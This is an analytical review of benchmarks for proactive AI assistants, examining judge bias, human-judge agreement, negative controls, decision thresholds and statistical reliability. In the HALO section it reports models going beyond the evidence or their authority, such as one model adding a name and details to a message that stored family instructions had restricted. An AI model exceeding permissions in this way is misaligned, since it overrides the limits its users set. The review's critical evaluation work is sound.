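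PROBE is precise because it accepts only one action, but this makes it more likely to miss useful help that its designers did not foresee. The other actions are supposed to be plausible but less effective, and they all score 0. People also found the task hard, even with shortened evidence. Three annotators who read a condensed version of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) averaged 0.71 for identification and 0.67 for resolution.

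PROPER (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds its rubrics around gaps in what the user knows. According to Harfi and colleagues, the categories of gap come from fixed templates specific to each subject area. Templates make grading more consistent, and an expert can check them once for a whole area. They work better for needs that many users share, such as the papers required for a visa, than for needs that arise from one person's circumstances, such as the order in which to load a hatchback.

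### One model as author and grader

GPT-5.4 wrote ProactBench's scenarios, plans and rubrics, played the user and graded the replies. GPT-5.5, a model from the same family, ranked first. The scores may therefore favor GPT-5.4's own style of help.

To check, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade the replies of seven models in 50 dialogues. GPT-5.5 still led on recovery turns, but by much less:

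| Judge | GPT-5.5's recovery score | Best other model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 27.5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |

The runner-up's score hardly changed, so almost all of the reduction came from lower grades for GPT-5.5. Harfi and colleagues call this consistent with mild self-affinity and treat the smaller leads as more conservative. If self-affinity is the cause, a difference of 17 to 19 points seems too large to call mild.

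The overall scores point the same way:

| Assistant | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |

Each judge gave its own family's model a higher score than either of the other judges did, by 5 to 7 points on average. With only three judges, this could be a coincidence. Qwen3.5-397B, which is not from the same family as any of the judges, came first overall with both Claude and Kimi as judges.

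Other studies of rubric-based grading disagree about self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with a ratio:

ratio = share of failed criteria the judge wrongly passes in its own answers / the same share for unrelated models' answers

A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On coding problems, where running the program shows whether it works, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct and the ratio describes only its rare mistakes. On medical conversations, which require more subjective judgment and are closer to ProactBench, its ratio was 1.54, and it overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick with a ratio of 0.71, were harder on themselves than on other models. On an instruction-following test, Pombal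 and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when two models, 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, graded their own and each other's answers against a rubric. Each judge's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by at most 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale. Self-preference varies so much between models that a result from two of them is weak evidence about GPT-5.4.

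Changing the judge also doesn't fully answer the objection, because all three judges used rubrics written by GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tend to propose the same next step, GPT-5.5 has an advantage under any judge that uses those rubrics. The missing experiment would have Claude and Kimi write new rubrics for the same turns and have each judge grade against each set. If GPT-5.5's lead depended on which model wrote the rubrics, the criteria would be favouring the kind of help it tends to give.

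### How closely the judges match people

Harfi and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's grades with those of 17 people recruited online. The people graded 60 replies using the same rubrics, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the 45 replies with at least three ratings, the majority grades compare with the judge's as follows:

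| People's grade | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass | 3 | 7 | 15 |

They agreed exactly on 29 replies, or 64%. Weighted kappa takes account of how far apart the other grades were. A disagreement of one step costs 1 and a disagreement between pass and fail costs 4, so the total here is 13 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 25. If the people and the judge had given out the same numbers of each grade independently, the expected total would be 61. The result is

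weighted kappa = 1 − 25/61 ≈ 0.59

This is moderate agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.79. It is enough to compare averages over hundreds of turns when the gaps are large, but a single grade is not very reliable.

The judge may also be slightly too strict. People gave the higher grade in 11 of the 16 disagreements, including all three between pass and fail. The evidence is weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, and the individual ratings were more balanced (58 higher than the judge's and 52 lower).

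People agreed with GPT-5.4 most closely on recovery turns, with a weighted kappa of 0.79 on 18 replies, which complicates the results from changing the judge. If GPT-5.4 grades recovery turns much as people do, Claude and Kimi may have been too harsh on GPT-5.5, and the larger lead may be closer to the truth. This remains unsettled because the study didn't compare people with the other two judges, and only seven of the 45 replies came from GPT-5.5. People could check this with little effort by grading GPT-5.5's recovery replies where the judges disagreed.

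The agreement in *π-Bench* is far higher. In its audit of 120 sessions, the majority of three human experts disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 1.48% of the labels for hidden intents and 2.66% of the checklist items. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with it at similar rates, between 0.9% and 3.5%. Agreement would remain high after correcting for chance, which can inflate raw agreement when one label is very common. At the average frequencies of the three labels, chance alone would produce agreement about 43% of the time, giving a kappa of roughly 0.97.

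The difference from ProactBench is probably partly due to the questions, since it is easier to judge whether a reply specifies the protein in each meal than whether it draws a new conclusion from two facts. The audit may also have raised agreement because the auditors reviewed existing judgments, and people may accept a plausible verdict even when they would have reached a different one themselves. Even these small disagreement rates matter when rankings are close. GPT-5.4, which served as both the simulated user and the judge, leads Claude Opus 4.6 on proactivity by only 1.5 points.

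## Wrong guesses, unwanted help and cases with nothing to infer

Every scored turn in ProactBench gives the assistant a need to find. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the benchmark never tests whether an assistant holds back when it should, and that every case in PROBE contains a problem to solve. A useless suggestion on a ProactBench turn scores 0, the same as no suggestion, so an assistant can always make one without lowering its score. Training a model to raise its score might therefore also teach it to push advice on people who wanted only an answer.

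Suppose policy A helps in 80% of conversations with a hidden goal and intrudes in 90% of those without one, while policy B helps in 65% and intrudes in 10%. A scores 15 points higher if only the hit rate counts, but subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives A −10 and B 55.

The subtraction gives intrusions and useful suggestions equal weight, and assumes that half of all conversations have a hidden goal. If only 10 in 100 did, A would help in 8 and intrude in 81, while B would help in 6 or 7 and intrude in 9. With equal weights, A scores higher than B only when more than about 84% of conversations have a hidden goal. A benchmark with no empty cases in effect sets that share at 100%.

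Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, found a real pair of models much like A and B. Their ProVoice-Bench has 1,182 samples of synthetic speech, split between cases where a voice assistant should step in and cases where it shouldn't. These are four of the seven configurations they tested:

| Model | Steps in when it should | Steps in when it shouldn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
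| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1% | 86.6% | 7.5 |
| Step-Audio-R1 with reasoning | 87.6% | 29.1% | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | 74.2% | 16.9% | 57.3 |
| Mimo-Audio | 49.1% | 25.5% | 23.6 |

Step-Audio-R1 without reasoning has the best hit rate of all seven and the worst difference.

Only one of the four ProVoice-Bench tasks involves hidden intentions, which the assistant has to infer from signs such as hesitation. In two others, the user has already said what to listen for, and in the last, the assistant corrects statements that contradict information on the user's phone. On the hidden-intention task, Step-Audio-R1 with reasoning scores 91.5% with an intrusion rate of 27.0%, and Qwen3-Omni with reasoning scores 57.8% with an intrusion rate of 2.8%. Step-Audio-R1 leads by 64.5 to 55.0 when the intrusion rate is subtracted from the score, but Qwen3-Omni leads by 52.2 to 37.5 if intrusions count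 double.

### Turning a scenario into a negative control

A *negative control* is a matched scenario with nothing to infer, where unprompted help is a mistake. A designer can make one by changing a single cue. The store worker's first cue might read, "My manager's put in 15 minutes with me after close next Wednesday." In the control, the worker could write, "My manager's put in 15 minutes with each of us next week to go over the new tills." Everyone on the staff now has the same meeting, whatever they want from the job. In the illustrative calculation, this change has the same effect as removing the cue, so a routine report becomes the most likely explanation.

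Unlike a cue-removal test, a control also needs a new rubric. Under that rubric, a good summary with nothing added passes, and any response that coaches the user on how to ask for more responsibility fails. An assistant that gives the coaching in both versions is probably reacting to the mention of a manager and a meeting, not to the purpose of the meeting.

The change can also create a need by accident. New tills might affect the cash figures, so an assistant could reasonably suggest marking the changeover date on the summary. Before using a control, the designer should show it to several people and ask what they would add to the requested work. If most of them would add something, the case can't serve as a control.

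*ProAct* (2026), a paper about a humanoid robot, includes a small test of this kind, confusingly named ProActBench. Ten of its 40 cases are traps, made by slightly altering cases in which the robot should act. In one, a person stands up to fetch water instead of to leave. In another, a person describes a sad film scene instead of their own distress. Each system ran every case three times. The published precision and recall imply that the full system wrongly stepped in on 10 of the 30 trap runs, and that GPT-5.1, when it made the decision on its own, did so on all 30.

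These results also show that a benchmark with few controls can give high scores to a system that intervenes too often. GPT-5.1's precision (the share of its interventions that were right) was 0.60, and it caught half the real cases. A robot that always intervened would have had a precision of 0.75 and caught every real case. Reporting the false-alarm rate on the controls separately would have made this problem obvious.

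Another solution is to score each scenario and its control together. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out explicit requests. Each of its 263 pairs consists of a task the agent should complete and a version with one change that means the agent should not complete it. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and acting at random has an expected score of at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Under this method, policy A would get at most 10% and policy B between 55% and 65%, depending on how many of its misses and false alarms fell on the same pairs.

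Even an assistant with a low false-alarm rate is likely to interrupt wrongly at some point if it has many chances to do so. If policy B's 10% false-alarm rate applied to each turn independently, the policy would intrude at least once in about 65% of ten-turn conversations with nothing to infer. *Speak When You See It* (2026) measured a similar effect in assistants that watch someone work through a task and warn of mistakes. The test checks for a warning every five seconds, and a single false alarm makes the whole step count as a failure. Qwen3.8-Max gave at least one false alarm in 52.9% of the steps in which the person had made no mistake.

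In tests with video or sound, the correct response to a control can be silence. *Omni-Life* (2026) has 110 videos where silence is correct and 290 that call for a response, and it gives no credit for silence when the system failed to run. A chat assistant has to reply, so a control for a sign-off message would have to accept a plain "Good luck with it", which ProactBench always marks as a failure.

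### When a guess is good enough to act on

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant has guessed the goal correctly, *b* the benefit of the right help and *c* the cost of the wrong help. Acting on the guess is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant should therefore act when

p > c / (b + c)

If the wrong help does as much harm as the right help does good, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm *c* is twice the benefit *b*, the threshold rises to 0.67. The store worker's goal has a probability of 0.65 after all three cues, which is above the first threshold but just below the second. In the second case, the assistant should ask a question or not raise the subject.

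A question has a cost too. Call it *k*, and assume that the user answers clearly and the assistant then gives the right help. Asking is worth p × b − k, which beats both acting and silence when

k / b < p < 1 − k / c

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, asking a question is the best choice for any probability between 0.10 and 0.95 if the penalty for asking is 0.1. If the penalty is 0.5, the range shrinks to 0.50–0.75. For the store worker, asking is right in both cases, and silence becomes better only if the penalty exceeds 0.65. Tang and colleagues also include the chance to help later in the value of silence. After two cues, for example, an assistant might do best to wait for the third.

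In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) trace the idea of weighing help against interruption to work by Horvitz in 1999. They compared five widely used coding agents and found no public documentation that any of them calculated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as an explicit choice.

The harm from unwanted help varies widely. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which software developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. An unneeded sentence at the end of a chat reply wastes a few seconds. The harm also depends on the kind of help. Offering to pick out the store worker's best shifts risks very little, but emailing the manager to ask for more responsibility could do serious damage if the guess is wrong. A benchmark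 that used the same threshold for both would be too strict about the offer or too lax about the email.

### PRISM and the problem of estimating probabilities

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant around a rule of this type. It estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer. It speaks when

p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help)]

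Each C is a cost. When the need is certain, the formula becomes the simple rule above, with *b* replaced by the cost of missing a chance to help. The threshold rises as the need becomes less likely. With equal costs, it is 0.50 when the need is certain and 0.91 when the need has a probability of 0.1. If the first estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, the system spends more time reasoning before it decides. This happened in about 11% of cases.

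Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on the 233 real events in Lu and colleagues' ProactiveBench. They report a false-alarm rate of 22.94%, down from 50.22% for an earlier model trained for the same task. This rate is the share of offers that the judges rejected. It doesn't measure how often the assistant intruded on people who needed nothing, so it can't be compared with policy A's 90%.

The full results suggest that PRISM hardly ever stayed silent. Its precision, recall, accuracy, false-alarm rate and overall score are all consistent with 178 accepted offers, 53 rejected offers and 2 silences, both of them mistakes. On those counts, it would have made offers at 231 of the 233 events. Its offers were better than the earlier model's, but the test gives almost no evidence that it had learned when to stay silent.

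An error in the formula may be part of the reason. According to an appendix, the code by default puts p(need) × C(missed help) in the numerator, where the cost of a false alarm should be, so the threshold falls as the need becomes less likely. With equal costs and a p(need) of 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 instead of 0.91, which lets almost any offer through. According to a footnote, all reported results use this version, though the footnote may refer only to one summary measure.

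The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The earlier model's overall score is identical to the one Lu and colleagues published using a different judge, so the two false-alarm rates may come from different judges. Qwen3-8B, the model Fu and colleagues used as the base for PRISM, already had a false-alarm rate of 26.67% before their training, although it missed about a quarter of the chances to help.

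Any such rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the guesses to which a system gives a probability of 0.8 should be right. When Fu and colleagues applied the need-based threshold to the untrained model's raw estimates, which were poor, it scored 70.3 on F1, while a cruder fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7.

### How often people reject unprompted help

*HALO* has the best evidence on what goes wrong when assistants act without a request. Ten models managed the affairs of 50 imaginary people through apps such as email, a calendar and a wallet. Each of the 400 scenarios has four to six events and contains a need, such as a missing item for a trip. The model sees the events up to some point, can search the person's files, and then takes at most one action. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of these responses and explained each rejection.

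They rejected 3,575 responses. In 2,188 of these (61.2% of rejections and 27% of all responses), the model acted too early or went further than the evidence or its authority allowed, which *HALO* calls over-proactivity. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late.

| Model | Took no action | Responses people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 69.8% |
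| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 41.5% |

Qwen3.8-27B never failed to act when it should have, because it almost always acted. The two best models held back far more often, but holding back doesn't guarantee a good result. At 201 moments where both Qwen models were tested, Qwen3.5-9B intervened 27 points less often than Qwen3.8-27B, and people accepted 14 points fewer of its responses. At 623 moments shared by two Gemini models, 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than 3.8 Flash, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower.

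The 61.2% figure depends on how the scenarios were built. Every scenario contains a real need, so silence is right only before the moment for helping or after it has passed. A test with more early moments would probably produce more premature actions. *HALO* acknowledges that its scenarios don't estimate how often these failures happen in everyday use.

Its method would still be easy to borrow. In the store worker's dialogue, help with the hidden goal would be premature right after the worker mentions the meeting, before any other cue appears. A designer could score that turn as a control without writing anything new. This would test whether the assistant waits for more evidence, while the version with the new tills would test whether it recognises that there is no hidden goal to infer.

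### Whether raters prefer proactive replies

Harfi and colleagues are more optimistic about unprompted help. They conclude that ProactBench scores "something users want to receive, not nanny-style overreach", because raters preferred rubric-guided replies in 80% of comparisons.

The wording of the rating question weakens this conclusion. Raters could choose "Response 1 is more helpful and proactive", the same statement about Response 2, or "About the same". Someone who found a reply more proactive but less helpful had no way to say so. The wording also implies that being proactive is good, which the study was supposed to test.

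The study also covered only one model and only recovery turns, when an extra suggestion interrupts very little. In 107 of the 144 comparisons, the ordinary reply had failed the rubric or earned only partial credit, so it was often little more than a polite goodbye. The eight raters were reading someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to deal with another suggestion just as they were about to leave for the event.

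Careless rating doesn't explain the result. One rater, who spent a median of only 20 seconds on each comparison, preferred the ordinary replies 80% of the time. Harfi and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone that fast, and excluding this rater raises the preference for the rubric-guided replies to 89.5%.

The finding is compatible with *HALO*'s because the two studies sampled different moments. Harfi and colleagues used only turns that the Planner had picked as opportunities to help, while *HALO* included moments when nobody should have acted. People may well like a specific, well-timed suggestion and still reject much of what assistants do unprompted. A study could test this by asking the same raters "Which reply would you rather receive?" on both ordinary turns and controls. Harfi and colleagues write that models should learn "when initiative is welcome" and note that attitudes to unsolicited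 advice differ between cultures.

### Goals that users keep to themselves

An assistant can guess a goal correctly and still do harm by mentioning it. Suppose someone planning a work dinner asks for dishes without soft cheese or raw fish, and for a drink that looks like a gin and tonic. Pregnancy is a likely explanation. The user may not have mentioned it because a colleague can see the screen, or because they consider it private.

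The decision rule can include this by subtracting a penalty for exposure, *e*, from the benefit of a correct guess, *b*. The threshold becomes c / (b − e + c). With *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, it rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If *e* is greater than *b*, no probability is high enough to justify naming the goal, even with better inference.

Asking "Are you pregnant?" exposes the guess as much as saying "Congratulations!" does. "Is there anything else I should plan around?" is more tactful because it lets the user decide what to disclose. But ProactBench and *π-Bench* give no credit for such general questions, with good reason, because asking them usually takes no insight. An assistant can also use the inference without revealing it, by suggesting a well-cooked main course and an alcohol-free gin and leaving out a dressing made with raw egg. A rubric for this scenario should pass a response that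 suggests this menu and fail one that congratulates the user, even though the congratulations are clearer proof that the assistant inferred the goal.

ProactBench's records don't specify whether the assistant may name the user's goal, since their check on the user's limits doesn't cover privacy. Even the store worker might object to seeing "your request for more responsibility" on a computer shared with other staff. Adding a field for this permission would let the Planner write a suitable rubric.

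Tang and colleagues argue that an assistant acting on a private goal must verify permission, never infer it from behaviour, and should collect and use only the information the service needs. In one *HALO* case, a family's stored instructions allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had also read the restriction, but it added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

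Users may also refuse an assistant's offer of help. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants in physical settings, records whether the system speaks again after a refusal and grades whether it respected the user's wishes. A latent-goal benchmark could include a simulated user who says, "I'd rather not get into that", and fail any later assistant reply that returns to the subject.

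## What the published scores show and how far they can be trusted

The published scores for both main benchmarks come from models available by spring 2026, so they describe that period and not today's limit. Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models in April. These are the pass rates for half of them, in percent:

| Model | Emergent (one cue) | Critical (several cues) | Recovery (after sign-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
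| GPT-5.5 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8 | 51.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The top six models are within six points of each other on emergent turns, so none clearly leads. Critical turns separate them better. GPT-5.5 is the only one of the 16 models that scored higher with several cues than with one. Harfi and colleagues suggest that small models fall below a threshold for combining cues. But Qwen3.5-9B passed 51.4% of critical turns, while Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from 2025, passed 14.2%. A model's age seems to matter at least as much as its size.

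Recovery turns were by far the hardest for the strong models, even though their rubrics were more lenient. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of them, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. Qwen3.5-9B's pass rate of 15.4% is based on only 156 of the 191 recovery turns. If it had failed the other 35, its pass rate would be 12.6%.

### What models do when the user signs off

Harfi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 1,079 failed recovery replies from eight models by type. Most of the replies offered no further help. In 44% of them, the model gave a generic closing, such as wishing the user a safe trip, and in 45% it repeated the work it had just finished. Another 6% were curt acknowledgements, and only 4% were suggestions unconnected to anything the user had mentioned.

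| Model | Generic closing | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 83% |

Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with GPT-5.4 on 87% of a sample of about 200 failures, so the overall pattern is probably reliable. However, the two main failure types overlap. The paper's example of a generic closing, GPT-5.5's reply about the packed food kit, also restates the rule about burritos and rations.

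Harfi and colleagues conclude that the low recovery scores reflect a "behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". The failure types support this, as does their preference study, in which raters preferred Gemini's replies when it had seen the rubric. However, a rubric can reveal the detail that matters, as the hatchback rubric does, so Gemini may not have had to find it. A better test would give every model the same general instruction, such as "when the user wraps up, suggest one next step based on something they mentioned". If recovery scores then rose sharply, the problem would be mostly the models' default behaviour.

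Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. Harfi and colleagues matched words in the rubric to earlier messages to estimate when the relevant detail first came up, which was about six turns before the recovery turn on average. A longer gap clearly lowered the score for only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 3.3 points per turn. With 16 models tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

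They also argue that recovery scores don't just measure how prone a model is to empty agreeableness. Across the eight models, the share of failures that were generic closings correlated at −0.23 with the recovery score. But the 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.56, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. After they controlled for general ability, the correlation was −0.71, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.07. They describe the two measures as "decoupled", but the −0.71 is better read as tentative evidence of a link, which eight models are too few to confirm.

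### Correlations with other benchmarks

To see whether ProactBench measures anything new, Harfi and colleagues compared its scores with those on six standard benchmarks covering science questions, general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and two kinds of programming. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

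| Scores compared with the six benchmarks | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Emergent | 0.80 |
| Critical | 0.86 |
| Recovery | 0.51 |
| The six benchmarks with each other | 0.83 |

Emergent and critical scores mostly follow general ability, but recovery scores follow it much less closely. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 by 89.6 to 85.0 on LiveCodeBench, one of the two programming benchmarks, and comes within four points of it on the other and on mathematics, yet it passes only a fifth as many recovery turns.

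Sixteen models are too few to say how large this difference is. A single correlation of 0.51 from 16 independent models would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.80. Harfi and colleagues give an interval of 0.29 to 0.71 for the average of all six recovery correlations, and 0.08 to 0.57 for the gap between recovery and the standard benchmarks. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, none of the six correlations is statistically significant. Such a strict test would often miss a moderate correlation in a sample this small, so the true correlations may still be above zero.

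The models aren't independent either. Ten of the 16 are from OpenAI or belong to the Gemini or Qwen families, and related models probably behave similarly. The sample also ranges from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to the best models of the time, so much of the 0.80 for emergent turns may arise only because weak models do badly at everything. It is little evidence that a science test could predict which of the top six models is best at inferring needs.

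Harfi and colleagues also used a procedure that picks the most informative set of benchmarks, and it picked recovery second, after the science test GPQA. The procedure favours scores that don't correlate with the others, so it would also favour a column of random numbers. Recovery scores are not random, since they varied by less than 2.1 points across three runs each of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. This consistency is better evidence than the selection order that recovery measures something real.

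### Proactive models and thorough models

The nine models in *π-Bench* scored between 43.1 and 67.0 for proactivity and between 52.1 and 67.6 for completeness:

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
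| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 |

The two scores diverge most for Kimi K2.5 and Seed2.0 Pro. Kimi came last on proactivity by ten points but fifth on completeness, because it often waited for the user to spell out requirements and then met them reasonably well. Seed2.0 Pro tied for fourth on proactivity but came last on completeness.

*π-Bench* takes these cases as evidence that proactivity and task completion are distinct. The distinction makes sense, but the evidence for it across models depends heavily on these two. The correlation between proactivity and task completion scores is about 0.43 across all nine models and 0.93 without these two. Kimi's proactivity also varied by role. It scored 70.1 on the pharmacist's tasks, close to Gemini's 71.0, but only about 41 on the marketer's and the financier's, where every other model scored at least 57.

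The gap also depends on the type of task. On five tasks about handing over legal work, the models averaged 84.1 for completeness and 38.1 for proactivity. In one of them, GPT-5.4 sent a good text message with the pickup slot, the documents required and the deadline for a reply, but only after missing details had come up in the conversation. On five tasks about drug design and similar work, proactivity was higher, at 84.9, than completeness, at 68.0. These gaps are hard to interpret because the two scores use different lists of items. A low proactivity score may mean that the annotators chose requirements that were hard to anticipate.

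*π-Bench* also reports that the more proactive models needed fewer turns. This is partly a result of the test's design. Each intent the assistant misses tends to add a turn, because the session can't end until the user has supplied it.

### Why 624 scored turns are less evidence than they seem

GPT-5.5's recovery pass rate of 37.2% has a published 95% interval from 30.4% to 44.0%. Harfi and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from the scored turns, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the pass rate varied between samples. This method treats the turns as independent.

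The turns aren't independent, because all 198 dialogues come from 25 scenarios about 19 people. The chatty user and the terse user who both load a hatchback appear to be the same scenario in two styles. A model that likes to offer packing lists will probably pass both, and a model that doesn't will probably fail both. The second dialogue therefore adds less information than a new scenario would. This is called *clustering*, and a standard formula estimates how much it matters:

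design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of turns per scenario, about 7.6 for recovery. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar results are within a scenario, from 0 (no more alike than results from different scenarios) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would provide the same information. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

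| If ρ were | Design effect | Equivalent independent turns | Interval for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 191 | 30–44% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 115 | 28–46% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 64 | 25–49% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 44 | 23–51% |

Harfi and colleagues don't report ρ. Resampling whole scenarios, keeping each scenario's dialogues together, would give a better interval. They did something similar in their preference study, resampling items instead of single ratings. Clustering matters even more for the overall scores, because each scenario has about 25 scored turns of all types. With a ρ of 0.1, GPT-5.5's overall pass rate of 61.5% would have a margin of about 7 points instead of 4.

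Comparisons between models are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because every model was tested on the same turns. A scenario that is hard for all models lowers all their scores, so it has little effect on the differences between them. GPT-5.5's 14.7-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on recovery turns is therefore unlikely to result from the scenarios being unusually easy or hard overall. It could still come from a few scenarios that happen to suit GPT-5.5, and resampling scenarios would also test that.

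One model wrote all the candidate scenarios for ProactBench, so even a correct confidence interval for its scores would apply only to similar scenarios.

The margins in *π-Bench* have a similar limitation. Its 67.0 ± 2.1 for GPT-5.4 is a standard deviation over three runs of the same 100 tasks, so it shows how repeatable the score is, not how it would change with other tasks or users. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points on average, but the lead varies greatly between the five simulated users:

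| User | GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4's lead over Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | −4.3 | 17.1 |
| Marketer | 3.2 | 37.0 |
| Pharmacist | −6.9 | 5.8 |
| Law trainee | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Financier | 4.3 | 37.7 |

Without the law trainee, Claude would be ahead. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Kimi for every user, so it would probably do so for other users as well.

### Testing models on another model's conversations

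In ProactBench's replay method, each model continues conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro started, so its score measures how well it takes over from Gemini. The model may also imitate Gemini's earlier replies. If Gemini spent seven turns answering only what the user asked, the model might do the same at turn eight, even if it would have behaved differently in a conversation of its own.

The main check on this is the set of 20 plans that Harfi and colleagues reran with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. The two rankings of the 11 models agreed less on each type of turn than they did overall (a rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings):

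| Type of turn | Rank correlation between the two sets |
|---|---|
| All | 0.80 |
| Critical | 0.76 |
| Emergent | 0.64 |
| Recovery | 0.59 |

Harfi and colleagues describe the rankings as robust. The overall correlation supports this reasonably well, though with only 11 models its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The evidence is weakest for recovery, the most distinctive part of the benchmark, where the correlation isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The 11 models don't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, the top two on recovery turns, so the check doesn't test whether GPT-5.5's large lead depends on Gemini's conversations.

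Each model's score on each type of turn changed by an average of 9.4 points, up or down. That is only slightly more than the average change of around 8 points that chance alone would produce, because each comparison sets only about 31 old turns against about 21 new ones.

In the published table, overall scores rose for ten models and fell for one, although the text gives the number of rises as nine. Scores rose by about 7 points on average, so Harfi and colleagues reasonably call their original scores conservative. The changes ranged from −1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B to +13.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a wide enough spread to change the order of models with similar scores.

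A more direct check would be to have several models hold their own conversations from the first turn, then compare their scores with the ones they got on replayed conversations. Each model would see different evidence, as in *π-Bench*, but the comparison would show whether replay favours some models.

### Simulated people and real ones

The users and their needs are invented in both benchmarks. ProactBench bases its users on synthetic profiles that match US population statistics, and all of them write in English. Harfi and colleagues warn against using the scores to decide whether a model is ready for use elsewhere. Many tasks in *π-Bench* are set in China, with meals priced in yuan and questions about Chinese tax law. Neither benchmark runs the same scenario in two cultural settings, so neither can measure how much the setting affects scores. *π-Bench* also tested every model with the same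 agent software, and other software might change the results.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses daily logs from 42 real people, collected over 28 to 44 days, and each person's answers to 100 questions about their preferences. One part covers whether a participant wanted help at a particular moment, according to the participants themselves. They wanted help at 111 of 254 moments (44%). These moments come from days on which the person had noted a reason for help, so the share across all days may be lower. In ProactBench, by contrast, every scored turn is meant to call for help.

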